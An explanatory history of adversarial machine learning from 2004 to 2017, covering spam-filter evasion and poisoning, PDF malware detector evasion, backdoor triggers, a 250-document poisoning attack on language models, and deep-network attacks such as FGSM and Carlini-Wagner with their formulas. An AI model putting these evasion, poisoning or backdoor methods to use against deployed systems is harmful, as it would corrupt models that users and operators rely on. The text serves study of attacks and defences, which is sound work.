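# How Attacks on Machine Learning Grew Subtler as Training on Clean Data Improved

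## Benign training, subtle attacks and how each is measured

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and defences against them. An attacker might reword an email so that a spam filter lets it through, or slip false examples into the data a company uses to train its next model. Researchers have published such attacks since 2004. Over the same period, models got much better at their ordinary work, such as recognising images, spotting malware and, later, writing text.

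Accounts of this history usually claim that attacks grew subtler while ordinary training improved. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, describes successive methods that fooled models with smaller and smaller changes to their inputs, and hidden triggers that became harder to detect. These accounts usually also claim that defenders responded to one type of attack at a time. *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023) calls current defences reactive because each guards against an attack that already exists. A timeline in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) shows the same pattern: a practical attack in 2014, a defence in 2015, stronger attacks, then a batch of defences at a single 2018 conference, most of which failed within the year. The textbook calls this a cat-and-mouse game and says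 it should stop.

The fifteen years at issue run from 2012 to 2026. Biggio (2025), in the keynote lecture *Wild Patterns*, recounts that in 2012 a deep network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition competition and an influential poisoning attack on an older kind of classifier appeared. The history starts a little earlier, with the first attacks on spam filters in 2004. By 2006, Barreno and colleagues were sorting attacks into those made during training and those made on a finished model. Many papers nonetheless date the field from 2014, when altered images that fooled deep networks became famous. Biggio and Roli (2017) call that date a misconception in an earlier review also titled *Wild Patterns*, and Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) were still correcting it nine years later in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of work.

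### Training and testing without an adversary

A classifier is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes a list of numbers, such as pixel values, and returns a label. Training adjusts the parameters to bring the model's answers closer to the correct labels on a large set of examples. The developers then test the model on examples not used in training and measure the share it labels correctly. If nobody has tampered with anything, that share is the model's clean accuracy.

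The procedure assumes that the training data, the test data and the inputs the model receives in use all come from the same probability distribution, as Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) state in *SoK*. Conditions are benign when nobody interferes with the data, the code or the inputs. *SoK* observes that most attacks work by changing the distribution, either during training or afterwards.

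Accuracy can also miss serious failures when the test data are good, because it is an average over likely inputs. A model can be badly wrong on inputs that almost never occur by chance without lowering its score. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives an example: if a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of showing it. An attacker searches for the failure deliberately and needs to find it only once. Clean accuracy and resistance to attack are therefore separate quantities, and whether raising accuracy lowers resistance has to be tested.

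### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

An evasion attack changes an input to a trained model. For example, a toy model might classify images of four grey pixels, each with a brightness on the usual scale from 0 to 255. It adds the first and third values, subtracts the second and fourth, and answers "dog" if the result is −20 or more and "cat" otherwise. For an image with values 120, 200, 80 and 40, the result is 120 − 200 + 80 − 40 = −40, so the model answers "cat". If an attacker brightens the first and third pixels by 8 and darkens the other two by 8, the result rises to −8 and the answer becomes "dog", though the picture has hardly changed. The altered image is called an adversarial example.

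A poisoning attack changes the training data. In the crudest version, the attacker adds a few cat pictures labelled "dog" so the model learns the wrong answer. This requires control of the labels, which attackers often lack. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus software assigns the labels. Clean-label poisoning doesn't require control of the labels, and every poisoned example has a label that a human would accept.

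A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular pattern, the trigger, is present. Attackers usually plant it by poisoning the training data, though they can also tamper with the model or its code. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) built a small backdoor using handwritten digits. They put a white patch in the corner of some images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled all the patched images as 7. With the right mix of other training data, the classifier often read any digit with a patch as a 7 and almost never made that mistake without one. An ordinary test set contains no patches, so clean accuracy does not reveal the backdoor. However, the attacker has to alter both the training data and, later, the input.

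### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues insist on one because a security claim without it is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes up to a certain size, a larger change that defeats it may be useful to know about, but it doesn't refute the claim.

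Attackers differ in how much damage they want to do. Some want the model to give one chosen input a chosen label. Others want to make the whole model useless, which is harder to hide because its accuracy falls for all users.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker can see everything about the model, including its parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the answers. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows something about the target. Anyone attacking an image classifier, for example, knows that its inputs are pixels and can guess what sort of pictures it was trained on. Such an attacker can train a substitute model, develop an attack on it, and try the same attack on the real target. If it works there too, the attack has transferred.

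An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Carlini and colleagues regard tests against anything weaker as close to worthless, because they can make a defence look stronger than it is. Many attacks on images follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the model's error. Some defences scramble the gradient, which makes the standard attack fail. But the adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them by estimating the direction some other way.

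The usual measure of defence is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still gets right under the strongest attack tried within a stated limit. Biggio says in his lecture that a failed attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack may succeed. A certified defence, which comes with a proof that no attack within the limit can work, gives a lower bound, but such proofs are feasible only in fairly simple cases, so most published robustness figures are provisional.

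### Measuring a small change

For images, researchers mostly measure subtlety with a norm, a formula that turns a list of pixel changes into a single size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the toy attack, each of the four pixels changes by 8, so the ℓ∞ size is 8 and the ℓ2 size is √(64 + 64 + 64 + 64) = 16. Changing only the first pixel, by 16, gives the same ℓ2 size and twice the ℓ∞ size, but does not fool the model.

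| Changes to the four pixels | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | Model's result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | −40 | cat |
| +8, −8, +8, −8 | 8 | 16 | −8 | dog |
| +16, 0, 0, 0 | 16 | 16 | −24 | cat |
| +5, −5, +5, −5 | 5 | 10 | −20 | dog |

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation size that a threat model allows. A researcher can fix ε and report robust accuracy, or look for the smallest change that fools the model on each input and report the average size. For the toy image, the smallest such change is 5 levels per pixel in the ℓ∞ norm.

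The norm of a change does not reliably indicate whether people will notice it. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that rotating a picture slightly changes nearly every pixel and produces a large norm, yet people barely notice. Erasing a few important edges can alter what people see while keeping the norm small. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural study in which no pixel p-norm matched human perception. Of the 32 papers it surveyed, 27 used these norms, and half of those did so because other papers had.

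Better measures may exist. The 2019 study also rejected distances computed from a neural network's internal representation, but *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that one such distance, based on AlexNet, had a 0.94 correlation with people's ability to notice several kinds of attack. It can still be wrong about individual images. Researchers still use the norms mainly because they are easy to compute and state exactly, and because, as Carlini and colleagues argue, a model that fails even this narrow test will almost certainly fail a realistic one.

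Text has no equivalent of ε, so a trend line in ε can't be extended to chatbots. Tekeste and colleagues describe a recent move from small perturbations to manipulated prompts, and a prompt can be long, fluent and fully visible. *Position* (2025) argues that security problems in language models are less clearly defined than the older ones and harder to evaluate.

### Counting poison

The usual measure of poisoning is the poison fraction, the share of the training data that the attacker controls, but it can be misleading for backdoors in language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch and planted a trigger that made them produce gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text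 for the smallest model, with 600 million parameters, and 0.00016% for the largest, with 13 billion. Measured by poison fraction, the attack on the largest model was about twenty times subtler, even though the attacker planted the same number of documents.

A lower fraction of poisoned data sometimes makes an attack more effective. In the digit experiment of Clarke and colleagues, 500 patched images made the classifier read other patched digits as 7 only 9.8% of the time. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without patches, the rate rose to 60.5%. Their explanation is that the model could at first associate the label 7 with the digits' shapes, but clean images of the same digits left the patch as the only feature that could account for the label. The effect occurs only when the clean data closely resemble the poison, but it still means that nobody can rank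 two backdoor attacks by poisoned fraction alone.

The fraction of training data that is poisoned is most useful as a measure when the attack does general damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a controlled share of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The loss grew roughly as a power of the poison rate. It makes sense to report both the number and the fraction of poisoned documents, and to say which kind of harm the attacker is after.

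Attackers can poison many examples for little money. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, for roughly $60. That is about 40,000 images, a large number by the standards of the gibberish experiment.

Defenders ultimately care whether an attack can be detected, either by a person who looks at the data or by a statistical test. A typical test flags training examples that sit far from the others in the model's internal representation. A prompt filter may flag text to which a language model assigns low probability. Vassilev and colleagues report that tests on training data work better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of it, so an attacker who poisons more data to improve the chance of success also raises the risk of discovery. But detectability depends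 on the test, and a new test may easily catch an attack that earlier ones missed.

### Three things called sophistication

The NIST taxonomy describes attacks as growing steadily more sophisticated. "Sophisticated" can mean that an attack makes a smaller change, uses a cleverer method, or requires less knowledge or access, and attacks can advance in one of these ways without advancing in the others.

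The toy model shows that the size of a change can be a misleading measure of an attacker's skill, because it also depends on the model. An attacker who knows only how to alter a single pixel must move it by 20 levels to get "dog", while one who spreads the change over all four pixels needs only 5 levels each. That improvement comes from a better method. If the better attacker then faces a model whose threshold for "dog" is −32 instead of −20, 2 levels per pixel are enough. This second reduction, of more than half, occurs only because the new model is more fragile on this image.

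Published perturbations may have become smaller because attacks improved or because the models changed. The smallest change that fools a model is a property of that model, and an attack may find only a larger one. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used formal verification to compute this minimum exactly. They showed that retraining a network on adversarial examples raised the minimum by a factor of 4.2, a result that holds for any attack. This kind of verification scales poorly to large networks, so the published record gives only the size of the change that an attack found for most models.

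A cleverer attacker does not have to aim for the smallest change, and Biggio and Roli list the belief that it does among the field's misconceptions. Early work on deep networks looked for minimal changes because researchers were studying how unstable the networks were. An attacker who wants to get past a filter does better to use the whole perturbation budget to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer. Attacks can also improve without becoming subtler, as when an adaptive attack defeats a defence at the same ε that the defence was built to withstand.

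Attackers also make progress when they need less access to the model, even if the altered image is no closer to the original. According to the NIST report, a black-box attacker can now fool many classifiers with fewer than a thousand queries. Attacks outside the laboratory often demand even less. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) reports a search for a real product or service where an attacker would need an indistinguishable change, which found no compelling case. The NIST report cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 pages that the detector had been uncertain about and identified 100 adversarial examples. The phishers had cropped, masked or blurred their images, and none had used the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

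## Spam filters, malware detectors and the first optimised attacks, 2004 to 2013

Spammers were attacking learned filters by hand before researchers studied the problem. They misspelled words that filters associated with spam and padded their messages with words common in legitimate mail. In 2005, according to Biggio and Roli, spammers began putting the whole message in an attached image, which text filters could not read. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that extracts text from images. Spammers then covered the images with random noise, much like CAPTCHAs designed to keep out bots, and defenders moved on to classifiers trained on the images' visual features.

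### Changing a few words

The simplest learned filters are linear. They give each word a weight, positive if the word suggests spam and negative if it suggests legitimate mail, and block an email if the weights of its words add up to more than zero. In his 2025 lecture, Biggio gives the example of an investment pitch that opens "Start 2007 with a bang!" To get it past the filter, the spammer writes "St4rt" and "b4ng" and adds "campus" at the end.

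| Word | Weight | In the original email | In the altered email |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | +2 | yes | no |
| bang | +1 | yes | no |
| portfolio | +1 | yes | yes |
| winner | +1 | yes | yes |
| year | +1 | yes | yes |
| university | −3 | no | no |
| campus | −4 | no | yes |
| Total | | +6 (spam) | −1 (accepted) |

The filter has no weight for "st4rt" or "b4ng", so the misspellings lower the spam score by 3 points, and adding "campus" lowers it by another 4. A person still understands the pitch. Linear filters are especially easy to fool this way because a word has the same weight in every email, so spammers who learn that "campus" lowers the score can add it to any message.

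Until 2004, designers had to rebuild a spam filter by hand each time spammers learned to beat it. Academic work on the problem began with *Adversarial Classification*, in which Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated spam filtering as a game between the spammer and the filter's designer. The designer predicts the best changes the spammer can make and trains a classifier that is optimal against them. In spam experiments, this classifier did far better than one trained in the ordinary way.

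The game assumed that the spammer knew the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought this unrealistic and studied an attacker who has to work out the filter by seeing which emails it blocks. For instance, the altered email in the table scores −1. If the spammer puts "start" back, the score rises to +1 and the filter blocks the email, so the spammer learns that "start" counts towards spam. With enough probes, the spammer can learn which words are worth changing. Lowd and Meek gave efficient algorithms for reverse-engineering linear filters.

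They measured an attack by its total cost to the attacker. To calculate this, they multiplied the size of the change to each feature by the cost of changing that feature by one unit, then added up the results. A small attack was therefore one with a low total cost. A recipient could easily see the odd spelling, but the spammer only needed the pitch to stay readable.

### Poisoning the filter itself

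In 2006, spam filter developers were still arguing over whether spammers could also corrupt a filter's training. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) describes a claim by the email security company Postini that spam padded with innocent words got past the filter, and that when the user corrected the mistake, the filter learned to treat those words as suspicious.

Two years later, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) that this kind of learning could make a filter useless. They attacked SpamBayes, which had more than 700,000 downloads. Their attacker sends emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words, which the victim correctly labels as spam and uses to train the filter.

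Before some smoothing, SpamBayes scores each word by dividing its frequency in spam by the sum of its frequencies in spam and in legitimate mail. A word that occurs in 50 of 5,000 legitimate emails and in none of 5,000 spam emails scores 0. If the filter then trains on 101 attack emails that contain the word, it occurs in 101 of 5,101 spam emails, or about 2%, against 1% of legitimate ones, and its score rises to 0.66. A few attack emails can do this to thousands of words at once, because most words are rare.

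Nelson and colleagues added 101 attack emails to 10,000 training messages, about 1% of the total, and SpamBayes then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. They took their word list from Usenet discussion groups, whose slang and misspellings made it more effective than an English dictionary.

This attack was large when measured in words. When the attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set, so the attacker controlled about 86% of the words. The attack looks subtle if we count messages instead, and it fits the definition of clean-label poisoning because every label was correct.

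A more focused version is harder to spot. Suppose a contractor wants to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam that mentions the rival's name, products and employees, and the filter learns to block emails containing those words. An attacker who sent 300 such emails to an inbox of 5,000 and could guess only 30% of the words in the target email changed the filter's classification of that email 60% of the time.

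Nelson and colleagues also tested Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), one of the earliest defences that clean the training data. For each incoming email, RONI trains one small filter with the email and one without it, then compares the two on 50 other messages. It does this five times with different samples and discards the email if the average harm is too great. Each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. A simple cut-off therefore caught all the attack emails with no false alarms. In a mailing-list thread headed *interesting paper*, Van Gasse (2008) reported already doing something like this by intuition when training a filter by hand.

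The test used filters trained on only 20 messages, so a single email the size of a dictionary had an outsized effect. RONI also failed completely against the focused attack. That attack targets an email that has not yet arrived, so the damage may not show up on earlier ones. A different defence, which adjusted the filter's cut-off scores to fit the poisoned data, kept legitimate mail out of the spam category but left almost all the spam marked "unsure".

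### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

SpamBayes scores each word separately, so adding words to an attack email never weakens the attack. The ideal attack email therefore contains every possible word, and finding it requires no search. In many other classifiers, the effect of a poisoned example depends on the rest of the training data, so an effective one is hard to guess.

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Only the training examples on the margin or on the wrong side of it, called support vectors, determine where the boundary lies. An SVM can also draw curved boundaries by using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are.

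Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, asked where an attacker should place one extra training example to do the most damage. Call the example x_c and fix its label. The attacker also has a separate set of validation examples xₖ with labels yₖ, each +1 or −1, and wants to solve:

maximise over x_c: L(x_c) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ))

Here f is the classifier the victim trains on the clean data plus x_c. The sum grows as f gets more validation examples wrong, or gets them right by too small a margin. The problem is bilevel, meaning that one optimisation contains another. The attacker chooses x_c to maximise the victim's error, but f is the result of the victim's training and changes whenever x_c does.

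Retraining the SVM for every possible position of x_c would take far too long. The authors avoided this with a property of SVMs. As long as the same examples remain support vectors, a small movement of x_c shifts the trained boundary smoothly. They could therefore differentiate the equations that describe an optimally trained SVM and calculate how the boundary would respond. The attack goes as follows:

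1. Copy an example from one class and give it the other class's label.
2. Train the SVM with this example included.
3. Calculate the direction in which moving the example most increases the validation error.
4. Move it a small step in that direction, update the SVM, and repeat until the error stops rising.

They tried this on handwritten digits, with SVMs that learned to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. In the runs they show, one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The same image with a false label but no optimisation did much less harm. The training set had 100 images, so the poison fraction was again about 1%, though a single example has unusual influence when there are so few images of 784 pixels each. Adding more poisoned images raised the error further, with a lot of variation between runs.

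Optimisation also made the images look more like their false labels. The bottom of a 7 labelled "1" became straighter, and the lower part of a 9 labelled "8" became rounder. The objective had no term for plausibility, so this small gain in subtlety was a by-product of optimising for damage.

The attack assumed more access than the spam attack did. The attacker had to know the training data, although a similar data set might work instead, and had to choose the poisoned example's label. Biggio and colleagues called the need to control labels an important practical limitation, since the users of a spam filter label their own mail. Later research on poisoning addressed this problem.

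### Following the gradient past a trained model

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, treated evasion the same way. Let g(x) be the classifier's score for an input x, positive for malicious and negative for legitimate. Starting from a malicious input x⁰, the attacker solves:

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

The function d measures the distance between the altered input and the original, and d_max is the perturbation budget. The attacker repeatedly takes a small step of size t against the gradient of the score:

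xᵐ = xᵐ⁻¹ − t ∇g(xᵐ⁻¹)

The attacker scales the gradient to length 1, so t alone sets the step size. If a step goes outside the budget, the attacker moves back to the edge of the allowed region and continues. The attacker seeks the lowest score within the budget, because a defender could shift the threshold slightly to stop an input that only just crosses the boundary.

For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights. In Biggio's spam example, it points first to "campus" and then to "university", which together bring the score to 6 − 4 − 3 = −1 without any misspelling. For a nonlinear classifier, the gradient differs from point to point, so the attacker recalculates it after each step. The method works for any classifier whose score has a gradient, including neural networks. Earlier evasion attacks had covered only linear classifiers and a few others with similarly simple boundaries.

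The descent can still fail, because far from the training data a classifier's score may be almost flat, or may lead the attacker into a region where no step gets the input accepted. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term to the objective, called the mimicry term, which rewards inputs close to known legitimate examples. It usually requires more changes to the input, but it guides the search where the score alone gives no direction.

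"Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time" (2013) first demonstrates its attack on a picture of a 3, altered so that an SVM would classify it as a 7. The changes were limited to 5,000 grey levels in total, or about 6 per pixel on the 0 to 255 scale. The attack can include a mimicry term, which pulls the picture towards known examples of a 7. Without it, the altered picture looked only faintly like a 7, yet the SVM reliably classified it as one. With it, the picture looked like a blend of the two digits. Deep network researchers soon discovered similar attacks independently, and went on to look for changes that people could not see.

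### The PDF malware reversal

Malicious PDF detection was an early case in which researchers announced that a classifier was robust and a better attack then undermined the claim. A PDF is a tree of objects, and the detector in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) records which of 6,087 common paths through the tree occur in a file and passes the result to a classifier. In the standard test, with no attack on the detector, an SVM classified 99.96% of files correctly and caught more malware than any of 43 commercial antivirus engines.

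The researchers then tried to evade the detector. Their attacker knew everything about it but could only add content to a malicious file, since removing parts might break the file. Adding one feature defeated a decision tree, which classifies a file through a series of yes-or-no tests. Against the SVMs, the researchers used what they considered the strongest conceivable attack of this type. They took the file that the classifier most confidently rated as benign and copied all its features into 5,000 malicious files.

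Detection accuracy fell to about 50% with a linear SVM, but with a nonlinear SVM that used the common radial basis function (RBF) kernel, the number of missed files rose only from 28 to 30. The paper gives the attack's success rate as 0.025%, although 2 in 5,000 is 0.04%. Šrndić and Laskov admitted that they had no rigorous explanation, but concluded that the robustness "must be rooted in its nonlinear transformation", which they thought an attacker would find hard to invert. They also suggested that classifiers people can interpret are easier to evade.

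In Šrndić and Laskov's own field trial, 1,842 malicious files with an identical structure reached the scanning service VirusTotal in one week of October 2012, and the detector classified all of them as benign. Šrndić and Laskov suspected that the files came from a tool that generates random variants of a file. The files lay just on the benign side of the detector's nonlinear boundary, and a linear SVM also misclassified them.

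The conclusion was also based on one failed attack, which copied a benign file into a malicious one. That attack did not use the nonlinear classifier's score to decide what to add, and the combined file had the features of both, so it may have resembled neither. A gradient attack uses the score to choose each change. It needs only the score's local slope at each step, so the attacker never has to invert the transformation.

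Biggio and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, made that attack later the same year. Their classifiers counted keywords in PDF files, and the attacker could only increase the counts. A linear SVM almost always failed after 5 to 10 added keywords. The RBF SVM withstood more additions, but the attack succeeded against it too, and the mimicry term raised the success rate further. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust than either, because their score was nearly flat for most malicious files and gradient descent had no slope to follow. The mimicry term largely removed this advantage.

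The attack also transferred. Built on a substitute classifier, trained on 100 files with labels obtained from the target, it worked nearly as well.

According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of PDF attacks, this was the first demonstration that nonlinear malware detectors are vulnerable at test time. The survey also notes that the attack changed only the numbers describing a file and never produced a working PDF. The experiment undermined the general claim about nonlinearity, but it did not repeat the original test, because it used different features and only 500 training files.

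Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto (2013), in *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb*, found another way to evade structural detectors. They hid malicious content inside a benign PDF instead of adding benign content to a malicious one. In tests with real files, this attack, which they called reverse mimicry, easily evaded several detectors. The earlier evasion test always started from a malicious file, so it could not have revealed this attack.

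A year later, Šrndić and Laskov (2014) provided the missing demonstration on real files. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, they attacked PDFrate, a public website that scored PDFs by a vote of 1,000 decision trees. They knew 135 of its 202 features from published descriptions and could manipulate 68 of them by inserting text into a part of the file that PDF readers skip but PDFrate scanned.

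PDFrate classifies files by a vote of decision trees, which has no usable gradient, so Šrndić and Laskov ran the gradient attack on their own RBF SVM and submitted the resulting files to PDFrate. They started from 100 malicious files in PDFrate's training data, 97 of which it had scored as 100% malicious. After the attack, the median score was 29% when their SVM was trained on the same data as PDFrate and 34% when it was trained on substitute data. The attack was stronger against the SVM itself and pushed every file far into the benign region. Šrndić and Laskov thought a detector built on this SVM would very likely have missed them all.

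This was the same type of kernel that had seemed almost immune in 2013. The features were different, so the comparison is not exact, but the most likely explanation is that the 2013 attack was weak. Attackers made progress here by using a better search method, and there is no sign that better training on clean data was the cause.

The new attack was not subtle by most measures. One altered file grew from 2,726 to 26,782 bytes, and the number of objects PDFrate would count in it rose from 14 to 922. According to the paper, the insertions were trivial to detect for anyone who knew what to look for.

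Smutz and Stavrou, who designed PDFrate, proposed a defence against evasion that later authors called vaccination. The defender alters some of the malicious training files as an attacker would and then trains on them. Smutz and Stavrou expected attackers to give the most important features random values typical of benign files. Šrndić and Laskov confirmed that vaccination stopped this attack when they simulated it on the feature values. On real files, however, the attack hardly worked, because changing one feature disturbs others. Against their own mimicry attack, which copied the features of chosen benign files, the vaccinated classifier's accuracy fell below 10%. Vaccination with examples of the mimicry attack restored protection, but a defender would need to know in advance which attack to expect.

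## Deep networks and changes too small to see, 2012 to 2017

Image classifiers became much more accurate on unaltered photographs in these years. The usual measure was top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, the share of test photographs for which a model's first choice among 1,000 categories is correct. AlexNet scored 56.9% in 2012. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared 18 networks in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* and listed 71.5% for VGG-16 in 2014, 78.0% for Inception-v3 in 2015 and 82.7% for NASNet in 2017. The error rate fell from 43.1% to 17.3% in five years.

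A deep network passes an image through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by learned weights and then applies a simple non-linear function. To train the network, developers use backpropagation to compute the gradient of the error with respect to the weights. The same procedure gives the gradient with respect to the pixels with little extra computation, so anyone who could train a deep network already had most of what they needed to attack one.

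### The closest wrong image

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked how stable such networks are. A tiny change to a photograph does not alter what it shows, so one would expect the label to stay the same. Their paper appeared at a conference in 2014. They posed the attack as an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

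Here x is the image, r is the change, f is the classifier and l is a wrong label of the attacker's choice. The second condition keeps all m pixel values between 0 and 1. Deep networks make this problem too hard to solve exactly, so Szegedy and colleagues gave a standard optimiser called L-BFGS an easier one:

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The loss is low when the network assigns a high probability to the label l, and the constant c sets the weight given to the size of the change. They searched over values of c to find the closest image that the network still labelled l.

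"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reported that, for every network and every image tested, a very small change to the image could make the network mislabel it. AlexNet, for example, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the average change was 0.0065 on a scale of 0 to 1, or less than 2 levels per pixel on the 0 to 255 scale.

Random changes do far less harm than changes chosen by the optimiser. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000, that the digits were hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Optimised changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to 0%.

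Accuracy and fragility did not consistently rise together in the digit experiments. Fooling a linear classifier with a test error of 7.4% took an average change of 0.062, and fooling a network with an error of 1.54% took 0.065. The most resistant model, at 0.14, was a linear classifier whose fit to the training data was restricted so strongly that it got 20% of clean digits wrong.

Some of the altered digits also fooled other models. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of MNIST. Digits altered just enough to fool the first network fooled the second only 5.9% of the time. Enlarging the changes from 0.062 to 0.1 raised the rate to 43%, so an attacker who could not see the target had to make a larger change. Random noise of size 0.1 caused errors 2.7% of the time.

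Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial images are so improbable that test sets never include them, yet so densely distributed that nearly every image has one close by. They also calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet could amplify a change to its input. The bounds for the eight layers multiply to about 790,000. Bounds this large prove little because the true amplification may be much lower, although small bounds would have ruled out adversarial examples.

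### Many small pushes in one direction

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler explanation. Linear classifiers also have adversarial examples, so the cause need not be specific to deep networks.

In vector notation, a linear classifier's score is w·x, where w lists the weights and x the coordinates of the input. Suppose an attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. This change is η = ε sign(w), and each coordinate then contributes ε|wᵢ|:

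w·(x + η) = w·x + ε Σ|wᵢ|

In the four-pixel toy model, every weight was 1 or −1, so a change of 8 levels per pixel moved the result by 8 × 4 = 32. If n coordinates each change by ε and the weights have average size m, the result moves by εmn. This shift grows with n, even though no coordinate changes by more than ε. The table uses ε = 0.01 and weights of 0.01 or −0.01.

| Coordinates | Σ\|wᵢ\| | Shift when the attacker picks the signs | Typical shift with random signs |
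|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.03 |

If the original score is −5, the attacker can push it past zero only in the second case. With random signs, most of the pushes cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of n. At 100,000 coordinates, the chosen change therefore shifts the score about 300 times as far as a random change of the same size. Inception-v3 takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, which have 268,203 coordinates.

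Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. They therefore treated the training loss J as if it were linear near the image, which gives the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the correct label. The attack needs one gradient and no search. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file, it changed how GoogLeNet, a leading network of 2014, classified an image.

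The method was faster but less subtle. To fool a network on 89.4% of MNIST digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range and about four times the average change in the earlier digit experiments. They justified this size by noting that each pixel is essentially either ink or blank, and that people can still read the altered digits.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted", though it offered a rival one. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), found that the score of the wrong label rises almost in a straight line on the way from an image to its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later found that networks are less linear in the direction of the fast gradient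 sign method than in random directions, and that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions. These results are compatible, since a line with many slight bends may still be nearly straight. The linear explanation is therefore a useful approximation of deep networks, though not an exact description.

### Repeated steps and a better objective

The fast method uses the gradient at the original image for the whole distance. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps instead and recalculated the gradient after each, as the 2013 evasion attack on digits and PDF files had done:

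xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)))

The clip function kept every pixel within ε of its original value. The attack changed each pixel by one level per step and took 20 steps when ε was 16. A second version steered the image towards the label that the network considered least likely, so that the network might label a dog as an aeroplane rather than as another breed of dog.

Iteration raised the success rate. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that the fast method gives error rates of 63–69% on ImageNet for any ε from 2 to 32 levels, while the iterated attack aimed at the least likely label gives error rates above 99%.

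Carlini and Wagner then changed what the attacker optimises. The ℓ2 version of their attack solves:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Here δ is the change and t is the target label. Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for label i, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. The function f measures how far the target's logit is below the highest logit among the other labels. If "cat" has a logit of 9 and the target "dog" has 6, f is 3. With κ = 0, f stops falling once the two logits are equal, and from then on only the size of the change matters. With κ = 5, f keeps falling until "dog" leads by 5, so the network makes the mistake with more confidence.

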